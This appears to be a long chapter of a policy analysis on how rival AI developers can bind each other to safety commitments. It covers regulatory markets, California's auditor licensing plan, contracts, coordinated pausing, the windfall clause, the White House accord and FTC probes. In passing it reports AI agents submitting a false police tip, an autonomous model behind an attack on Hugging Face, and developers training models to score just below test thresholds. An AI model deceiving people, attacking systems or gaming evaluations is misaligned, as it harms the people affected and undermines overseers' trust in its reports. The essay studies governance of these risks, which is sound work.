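Hadfield and Clark (2023) set out that plan in *Regulatory Markets*. Jack Clark is the Anthropic co-founder who later defended his company against the charge of regulatory capture. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves lack democratic authority. Their proposal divides the work:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
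2. Private organisations apply for a licence to regulate, showing how their methods would achieve those outcomes.
3. Every AI company must buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and checks that they follow them.
4. The government monitors the results and can suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence.

Each company must have a regulator but can choose which one. Private regulators compete for clients, so each has a reason to find cheaper and less disruptive ways of keeping its clients safe. One might develop software that monitors training runs automatically, while another relies on resident inspectors. Lawyers in England and Wales already work under a system with some of these features. A public board oversees several approved regulators, and some law firms can choose between them.

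The advantage for rival AI developers is that they would all have to achieve the same outcome, even if their detailed rules differed. A private regulator could also hold licences from several governments and apply one set of rules across borders. The proposed FRONTIER Act has a partly similar plan for licensed assessors, who would assess the largest developers but not write their rules.

#### Would companies choose the most lenient regulator?

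A private regulator that depends on its clients' fees is tempted to be lenient with them, just as an auditor is, and it has more power to abuse because it also writes the rules. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this. A regulator that lets its clients miss the required outcomes should lose its licence, and with it all its income.

That reply is convincing where accidents are frequent enough to compare regulators' records. A government can soon tell whether self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash more often than those overseen by another. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose the government accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster per developer per year, but a lenient regulator lets each of its three clients run a risk of 1 in 100. Over five years there is still an 86% chance that none of them causes a disaster, which would leave the lenient regulator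 with the same record as a strict one. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by smaller incidents, near misses and its own checks.

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han use an evolutionary model of regulatory markets to examine what the government should reward regulators for. They find the same weakness in bounties that Alalawi and colleagues found. Bounties pay regulators only for catching offenders, but a strict regulator's clients behave safely, so it has nobody to catch. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have detected.

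To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose strict testing costs a regulator one unit more than lax testing, and the reward is two units. Companies are safe under the strict regulator and unsafe under the lax one, which catches one in five unsafe companies.

| Reward scheme | Strict regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0.4 |
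| Vigilant incentive, government finds every miss | 1 | 0.4 |
| Vigilant incentive, government finds half of all misses | 1 | 1.2 |

The bounty favours the lax regulator, while the vigilant incentive favours the strict one only if, with these numbers, the government discovers more than 62.5% of the cases that the lax regulator missed. A government that licenses private regulators because it lacks expertise would therefore still need considerable expertise. A company might also pay its lenient regulator enough in fees to outweigh any reward from the state.

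The market would also be very small. With five or six frontier developers, perhaps two or three private regulators could survive, and losing one client could ruin any of them. The government might hesitate to revoke a licence if the remaining regulators couldn't take on the work. Smaller AI companies would enlarge the market, but most of them need much less specialised supervision.

### California's November recommendations

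The recommendations Newsom ordered would move California much closer to a regulatory market. The Government Operations Agency prepared the 85-page plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency office and the outside experts. Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests, assess developers continuously, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that verification would be mandatory throughout training, development and deployment. An outside assessor could therefore examine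 a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack before any release.

| | Laws signed in September 2026 | November recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside verification | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Standards | The agency considers existing ones when it sets criteria for IVOs | The state sets minimum standards for developers |
| Status of IVOs | Optional designation | Licence, which the state can revoke |
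| Who chooses the IVO | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Who must receive the findings | The developer, after a covered audit | State regulators, without redactions |

The plan differs from Hadfield and Clark's original idea on who chooses a developer's auditor. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel wants California to consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. Assignment would relieve some of that pressure and stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors. But it would also end the competition for clients that was supposed to make private regulators inventive. The state could replace that competition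 by giving more work to IVOs whose findings stand up to later checks. For the few companies at the frontier, where a lenient verdict could do the most damage, losing some competition seems acceptable.

The state would also gain the power to order a shutdown if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. An IVO's warning would then have more force than any certificate, since the state could act on it without the developer's agreement. Other proposals would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and allow limits on using AI to design its successors.

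None of this is binding. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The legislature weakened SB 813 before passing it and may weaken this plan too, and a federal law could still override whatever California adopts. A developer that wants an IVO's verdict on a rival has to wait for the state to designate the first IVO, and then for the rival to hire one and publish the result.

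## Contracts that bind rivals

Developers can bind each other by contract without waiting for legislation. Each could promise the others to finish certain tests before using a new model. If one broke that promise, a court or an arbitrator could order it to pay damages or comply. Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, and even a lawful agreement is useful only if someone can enforce it.

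### What makes a promise a contract

In English and American law, a promise becomes a contract when the parties agree and intend to be legally bound, each gives something in exchange, and the terms are definite enough for a court to apply. There must also be a remedy that a court will order if a party breaks the promise. An agreement among four developers to release only safe models would have to meet these requirements.

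Reaching agreement is the easiest part, but companies often choose words that commit them to little. For example, CNA quotes the White House as saying that signatories of its accord "committed" to minimum internal standards but "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance. A company that tried but failed to arrange that review would not have broken its promise.

Consideration is the legal term for what each party to a contract gives in exchange. A promise can count as consideration, so four developers that each promise the others to test their models have all provided it. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to count a promise to do what the law already requires, so a contract that merely repeated SB 53 might not be enforceable.

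A contract term that only requires a model to be "safe" is too vague to enforce, because two engineers could disagree about the same model in good faith and a judge would have no standard for choosing between them. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a more definite approach in its analysis of agreements to slow AI development. If a model reaches a capability checkpoint, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, it must pass agreed alignment checks before the developer continues. A judge could apply that term if the contract also fixed the success rate, the set of vulnerabilities and the number of attempts. But a developer that knows the exact checkpoint might train its model to score just below it.

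In a civil case, a rival must also show that the breach probably happened, using logs and messages that the other company holds. A court can order the company to hand them over, but only after the rival has learned enough to sue. The contract can make a breach easier to prove by giving an outside auditor access from the start and treating any refusal to admit the auditor as a breach.

Damages, the usual remedy for breach of contract, suit safety terms badly. They aim to put the injured company where it would have been if the other had kept its promise. A law student's post on English law, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, explains that a company can recover only losses that both sides knew might result from a breach, and that courts ignore losses they consider "remote speculation". If a developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, its rivals may have lost customers to the early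 release but will struggle to show which ones. If something does go wrong, most of the harm may fall on people outside the contract, and any payment comes long after the accident.

A company may therefore do better by breaking the contract and paying damages, which economists call efficient breach. In the earlier example, releasing six weeks early brought in an extra $540 million. If rivals could prove losses of only $100 million, the company would still gain $440 million, even if it were certain to lose in court.

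### Remedies that fit better

The developers can avoid arguing about losses by fixing the damages in advance, but courts limit the sum they can set. English courts will not enforce a sum that is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the injured party, and American courts generally ask whether it was a reasonable estimate of the loss. These rules limit deterrence when breaches are hard to detect. If only one breach in five were detected, the agreed sum would have to exceed $2.7 billion to outweigh a gain of $540 million, and a judge might well call that a penalty. If auditors found half of all breaches, about $1.1 billion would be enough.

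Developers could also put money in escrow, where a neutral third party holds it and pays it out only on agreed conditions. Suppose four developers each deposit $1 billion, and any that uses an untested model forfeits its deposit to the other three. Those three don't have to collect the money from an unwilling rival, and all four can see from the start that everyone has something to lose. But if capital costs 10% a year, each deposit costs its owner $100 million a year, and a court may still order the escrow agent to return a forfeited deposit if it considers the forfeiture a penalty.

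The other three would profit from a finding of breach, so somebody else has to decide whether there was one. A panel of technical experts could do so faster than most courts. The developers could appoint the experts as arbitrators. Courts in more than 170 countries, including China, generally enforce arbitrators' awards under a 1958 convention. The developers could also ask an expert to settle one narrow question, such as whether a test ended before anyone used the model. According to the law student's post, English courts rarely set aside such an answer, but developers would want sceptics about AI on the panel, and the experts' judgement could become outdated. An outside body could reduce both problems by choosing the experts for each dispute. Since arbitration is usually private, the contract should also let every signatory read the result.

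Only a court order, or a similar order from an arbitrator, can stop a release before it does harm. A judge can order a company to do what it promised (specific performance) or forbid it to act (an injunction), but usually does so only where money would be an inadequate substitute. That condition may help a rival enforce safety terms, because courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, treat harm as irreparable if any award of damages would be speculative (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020, *The Windfall Clause*). Uncertainty that would defeat a claim for money can therefore support an injunction, although the rival must show more than a vague fear of future harm.

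A judge can more easily enforce a promise not to release a model before a certain date than a promise to test it carefully, because the testing might need constant supervision. English courts will not order specific performance if it would force a company to break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith. A developer that had already sold access to an untested model might therefore escape an order to withdraw it, so its rivals would need to go to court before the sale.

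### A conditional contract among four developers

The four developers must also decide how many of them have to sign before the contract binds anyone. Suppose a developer gives up 2 units of value by showing restraint, but each of the four, including itself, gains 1 unit because an accident at any one of them would hurt them all.

| Developers showing restraint | Payoff to each that does | Payoff to each that does not |
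|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | – |

If all four developers hold back, each gains 2, but a developer that holds back alone loses 1. Whatever the others do, each developer is better off by 1 if it does not hold back, so without a contract none of them will.

Now suppose a contract takes effect only when all four developers sign it. If the other three sign, a developer gets 2 by signing and nothing by refusing. If any of the other three refuses, the developer gets nothing either way. Signing never leaves a developer worse off, so it can sign without trusting its rivals to do the same.

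The drawback is that each developer can veto the contract. A developer that doubts the danger can block it, and one that wants the contract can still threaten to refuse unless the others grant it special terms. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had a similar weakness. It needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions, so once the United States pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russian entry to the World Trade Organization.

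If three signatures are enough, no single developer can block the contract. But once three have signed, the fourth gains 3 by staying out and only 2 by signing, so each developer would prefer to be the one that stays out. If each signs with a probability of 75%, none can do better by changing its own probability, and there is a 26% chance that fewer than three sign and the contract never starts.

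Trying for unanimity first therefore makes sense for a few developers of similar importance, with a deadline so that nobody can hold up the talks indefinitely. The list should include only companies whose conduct matters and that could realistically sign. Adding a Chinese developer to an American contract, for instance, could give a veto to a company whose government would never let it join. A threshold of three works better if signing brings a benefit that outsiders can't get, such as shared security tools or cheaper insurance. If that benefit is worth more than 1, the fourth developer gains by signing too.

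A threshold of three also assumes that the outsider does not overtake the signatories. If its lead reduced each signatory's payoff by more than 1, the three would be worse off than with no contract.

Signatories can still cheat. If all four have promised restraint and one secretly breaks its promise, its payoff rises from 2 to 3 and each of the others loses 1. Agreed damages of 3 would match the others' combined loss, so a court would have little reason to call them a penalty. They would also deter cheating as long as more than a third of breaches were discovered.

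The contract also needs rules for leaving. Under the unanimous version, a developer that leaves ends the contract and returns to a payoff of 0. If three signatures are enough, the other three developers stay bound, and the one that leaves gets a payoff of 3 from then on. The three-signature version should require a long notice period or a payment from any developer that wants to leave.

### Coordinated pausing

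*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) applies the idea of joint restraint to dangerous capabilities. Developers would test their models, and any developer whose model failed would pause certain research and development. The others would learn of the result and pause related work. All of them would resume only after analysing the capability and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions of this scheme, two of which rely on contracts.

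| Version | Why a developer pauses | Is it a contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The public puts pressure on it | No |
| Collective agreement | It has promised its rivals to pause | Yes, if the developers intend to be legally bound |
| Single auditor | It has agreed to pause if the shared auditor fails any participant's model | Yes, at least with the auditor |
| Legal requirement | A law obliges it to | No |

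A developer that finds a dangerous capability today has a reason to keep quiet, because it may have to stop work while its rivals carry on. Coordinated pausing removes much of that reason by stopping the rivals too, but it also exposes each company to the others' mistakes. If each of four models has a 5% chance of failing a test by mistake, there is a 19% chance that at least one false alarm stops all four companies. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the failure would cut that chance to about 1%.

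A developer that warns its rivals directly about a dangerous capability in its model also reveals that it is ahead. A single auditor could tell the other developers which work to stop without revealing whose model failed or how well it performed. Holland & Knight lists trade secrets among the legal risks of pacing agreements, along with directors' duties to shareholders and the question of who is liable if something goes wrong.

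### The windfall clause

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a contract that concerns profits rather than tests. A developer would promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. Their illustrative version works like an income tax, with rates that depend on the company's profits as a share of world output:

| Share of world output | Portion of profits in this band that the company gives away |
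|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At the time of the proposal, only Saudi Aramco's profits reached the second band. Apple's were about 0.06% of world output. The proposal gives the example of a developer that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. The developer would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion.

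Signing could be cheap while such profits look unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, after discounting for the decades before any payment. They argue that directors could accept this under Delaware law, because courts judge a decision by its expected value when the company made it. At a 20% chance, the same calculation gives $13 billion, so a developer that expects to earn these profits has the most reason not to sign.

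The clause could also reduce the incentive to race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies that all promise to donate part of the prize and so compete for a smaller one. But at the rates above, the company in the example keeps more than 90% of its $5 trillion, which is still a huge incentive to race. The clause would therefore do more to spread the gains than to make developers careful.

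Rivals could not enforce the promise either, because the other parties to the contract would be distributors, the organisations that receive the money and spend it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the promise, either because the distributors give something in return or because the law favours promises to charity. They propose that the company start paying the 1% rate well before a windfall, partly because early payments would be evidence that it meant to be bound.

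The company would have a strong incentive to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest covering subsidiaries, so that it could not hide profits in them. They also point out that the price it received for selling its technology would count as profit, but this helps only if the price is high enough to reach the upper bands. A developer could sell or license the technology before its full value was clear, to a buyer that had never signed. The law student's post warns that English courts would not undo such a deal if the buyer acted in good faith, and might dismiss the lost windfall as speculation. A companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, concludes that the lack of remedies could make the clause practically unenforceable in English law. Promising shares instead of cash might help, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to issue them.

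### What rivals have signed

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shows what competing developers have been willing to sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement on sharing information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes. It covers three subjects:

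- Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with models.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously.

Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used it to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. This is the Forum's own account, and it does not measure how much safer any model became.

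The agreement succeeded partly because it requires little restraint. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a member that shares one can expect useful warnings in return, and it does not have to delay a product. Sharing is also voluntary, so competitors have no right to hear about an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, even though it involved autonomous models, one of the listed subjects. The strictest duties probably protect what members share, since the Forum says its system keeps exchanges confidential and safeguards intellectual property. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage companies to share more.

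Three of the members may go further. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies planned to set up a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Joining such a body can create a contract if members agree to follow its rules and accept fines or expulsion for breaking them. Expulsion would deter a company only if it valued membership. Meta and xAI, like the fourth developer, would have a reason to stay outside and benefit from the others' caution.

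### The same terms from a shared counterparty

Rivals can also take on the same obligations without promising each other anything. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same cloud provider, insurer, investor or government buyer, which puts identical safety terms in every contract. That counterparty can refuse to supply, insure, fund or buy from a company that breaks the terms. Each developer still needs to know that its rivals accepted the same terms, so the counterparty should publish the terms and promise not to grant private exceptions.

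A cloud provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can cut that customer off. Microsoft, for example, sells computing power to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also builds its own models and has invested in both companies, so a developer might not trust it to enforce safety terms fairly. Google, Meta and xAI have their own large data centres, so they could avoid an outside provider's terms. An investor can release its money in stages as a company passes agreed checks, but it may prefer the profits of an early launch. Insurers have a stronger interest in caution, but only for losses up to the largest they can pay for.

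Shops that accept payment cards already work under an arrangement of this kind. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require them to follow a common security standard, through contracts with the banks that process their payments. Competing retailers comply because they can't afford to lose card payments. Some of the terms are precise. For years, the standard required companies to install critical security patches "within one month of release". Even so, Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before hackers began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its systems.

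Competing AI companies share the US government as a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That month Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to include common terms in new contracts for large language models, requiring the models to meet two principles, on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. If a company breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract, and "decommissioning costs shall be charged to the vendor".

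These terms are about political bias rather than catastrophic risk, and "ideological neutrality" is as hard to define as "safe". They also cover only the models that agencies buy, so they would not have applied to the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But a safety term could take the same form. An agency could require a developer to finish a named test before any internal use of a new model, admit an inspector, and correct a breach within 30 days or lose the contract.

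Under the voluntary White House accord, the companies were due to announce by the end of 2026 a process for controls that "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA. That wording fits the Hugging Face attack, but the accord requires only an announcement by that date and does not define "unexpected". The government buys nothing under the accord, so it has no payment to withhold.

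Purchase contracts would give a developer a reason not to release early, though perhaps not a strong enough one. A developer that gained $540 million from an early release would still come out ahead if it lost a $200 million contract. To deter it, several large customers would have to adopt the same terms and treat a breach of one contract as a breach of all.

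## Public pledges and when the law enforces them

A developer can also promise the public that it will be cautious, without negotiating an agreement with its rivals or anyone else. But nobody gives the company anything in exchange, so nobody can normally sue for breach of contract if it breaks the pledge, and it can usually withdraw the pledge when it likes.

If a rival slowed down because it believed the pledge, it might have one legal claim, promissory estoppel. Under this rule, American courts sometimes enforce a promise if its maker should have expected others to rely on it and they reasonably did so to their detriment. But most safety policies come with a warning that they may change, so a rival would struggle to show that relying on one was reasonable.

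### What a rival can infer

A pledge that a company can withdraw is fair evidence of the company's current intentions, but weaker evidence of what it will do once caution becomes expensive. Suppose abandoning the pledge would cost the company $100 million through lost customers and staff. The company keeps the pledge as long as it would gain less than $100 million by dropping it. If the chance of the gain staying below that amount is 80% each year, the pledge has a 51% chance of lasting three years and a 41% chance of lasting four. A rival that needs to be more than half sure can rely on it for three years at most. In the earlier example, releasing a model six weeks early brought in $540 million, far more than the company would lose by abandoning this pledge.

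A precise trigger makes a pledge more credible because outsiders can see when it applies. They also need someone to check whether the company has kept it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team doing this research never received that much. Outsiders couldn't check for themselves because only OpenAI had the records.

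Pledges also build more trust if withdrawing from them is slow or damaging to the company. A company could promise 90 days' public notice before it lowers any safety standard. It could still leave, but its rivals could count on the standard staying in place for those three months and would have time to respond. Matching pledges further discourage withdrawal, because a company that withdraws gives the others a reason to do the same. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators could work this way, if the two companies give evaluators similar access.

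### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to step aside for a safety-conscious project and help it build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The promise is more specific than most pledges because it includes a typical trigger, which is that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

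The trigger still depends on OpenAI's own judgement. If Anthropic asked it to step aside, OpenAI could reply that it was closer to AGI, that Anthropic had the wrong values, or that the chance of success was only 40%. No outsider has authority to overrule these answers. OpenAI also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", so a rival would have to negotiate a contract before receiving any help. Courts rarely enforce a promise to reach an agreement later.

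No rival has an obvious right to sue over the clause in OpenAI's charter. An attorney general who supervises OpenAI's non-profit parent might argue that the charter helps define the non-profit's charitable purpose, but the vague wording would make the case hard to win.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman listed the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns among the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI abolished the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman's *Our principles*, published in April 2026, omits the clause. In it, he expected only that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

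Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But the charter was still on the company's website in June. Altman promised in the same post to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the clause. A rival therefore can't tell whether OpenAI still stands by its promise to step aside.

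### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out which safeguards the company needed before its models reached each level of dangerous capability. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind.

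Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* compares the old and new terms and points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic must pause | Anthropic may pause but need not |
| Very strong protection against theft of models | A requirement for Anthropic at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
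| Plans for future safeguards | Conditions for going further | Public goals that Anthropic grades itself on |

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race, no company has such a lead, so the new policy would not require a pause when rivals have the most reason to want one.

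Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced the new version. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the remaining safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

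Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. An Anthropic employee replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of that post, a critic objected that the policy had clearly read as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the commitment itself.

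The employee may be right about the policy's exact terms, but the critic has the better point about trust. A rival reading the old policy could not have known how much imitation Anthropic required, or by when. Anthropic also withdrew the promise when a rival would have needed it most, as the safeguards it covered were becoming difficult and expensive.

The new policy replaces the promise with more evidence. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. According to Anthropic's version history, an April amendment lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, request a review and approve the reviewers. In the autumn, Anthropic postponed training its next model even though its policy no longer required a pause, which shows that a company may take precautions it has not promised to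 take.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is only 308 words long. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems.
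- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. Two signatories could therefore hire auditors who ask quite different questions, and both truthfully claim to have complied.

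The Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* reports that the White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the accord lacked the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports in companies' commitments under President Biden. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

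An incident soon after the signing showed how the administration might respond to problems. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The White House said it expected full transparency, and that reporting such incidents to the authorities and correcting them was "not optional". It described this as a national security obligation but announced no penalty.

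Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have until about the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadlines that the companies accepted on 3 December also cover the internal team, according to CNA. These deadlines let rivals see whether a company is late, but not whether its standards are good, because each company sets its own.

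The administration has been even less open about its other voluntary scheme, under which the government reviews frontier models before release. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. A confidential review may help the government, but it can't reassure a competitor that doesn't know what the review covers.

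### How well companies kept earlier promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing, security and reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company against a detailed rubric, using only its public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on that measure.

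These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company could protect its model weights well but publish nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves. Rivals would still find it hard to separate disclosure from conduct, because they can't rely on precautions they have no evidence of.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, another group of 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Anthropic's decision to drop its own commitment to pause is hard to reconcile with that promise.

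Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, some after the deadline. xAI produced only a draft in time and finished its framework in August. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all 12 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices already found in the 12 frameworks would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had specified the capabilities that would make it stop development. The criteria go well beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a low score does not show that a company broke its promise. A company could claim to have kept the promise with a framework that contained very little.

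Companies and their critics can also disagree about whether a promise has been broken, and the Seoul commitments did not name anyone to settle such disputes. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google, which had described the early release as experimental, said it was fulfilling the commitments.

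### When a broken promise is deception

A company can withdraw a pledge, but it may not mislead people about whether it is keeping one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. The FTC's test for deception, quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), is whether a material claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. In a policy statement proposed in July 2026, the FTC confirmed that AI products are not exempt.

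Suppose a developer's website states that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before any employee uses it. If the developer has never done so, the statement is false. If it does so for a year, then stops and announces the change, it has probably deceived nobody. If it stops but leaves the statement online, the deception begins when it stops. Deception law therefore lets a company lower its standards but gives it a reason to do so openly. Rivals can then treat a pledge that remains online as some evidence that the company still follows it.

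The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose. A hospital might care how a developer tests the model it buys, but it is less clear that anyone chooses a chatbot because of its developer's rules for unreleased research models. Deception law may therefore give the least protection to those rules, which matter most to rivals.

Even when the FTC proves deception, it usually can't fine a company for a first offence. It obtains an order, typically lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, accepted an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Under a similar order on safety, an outside body would judge whether a developer had kept its pledge, and the developer could face penalties for breaking it, but only after it had already been caught in a deception.

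#### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC is examining what AI companies have told the public. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that the commission expected to demand information within weeks. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported this the next day, and a spokesperson confirmed it to CBS News. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) says the FTC wants documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC planned to send demands to other organisations later.

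The FTC can demand documents from a company without accusing it of breaking the law. It had already sent OpenAI such a demand in 2023, asking for every advertisement or public statement about what its products could do, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. If the new investigation leads to a public case, rivals may learn how closely each company's safety claims matched its practice. Until then, the FTC will keep most of the evidence confidential.

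Including METR in the investigation could make the FTC harder to deceive, because evaluators have seen material that could show whether a company told the truth. But developers may show evaluators less if they expect the FTC to obtain the evaluators' notes.

#### Lawsuits by states and rivals

States can often seek penalties for a first offence. On the same day the FTC sent its demands, Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Nagle's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety* (2026) describes the suits as coordinated. They mostly concern harm to young and vulnerable users, but also challenge OpenAI's broader promises. Arizona argues that the company put commercial priorities above its public-interest mission, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*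 (2026). OpenAI pointed to its protections for young users and said that no system was perfect. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

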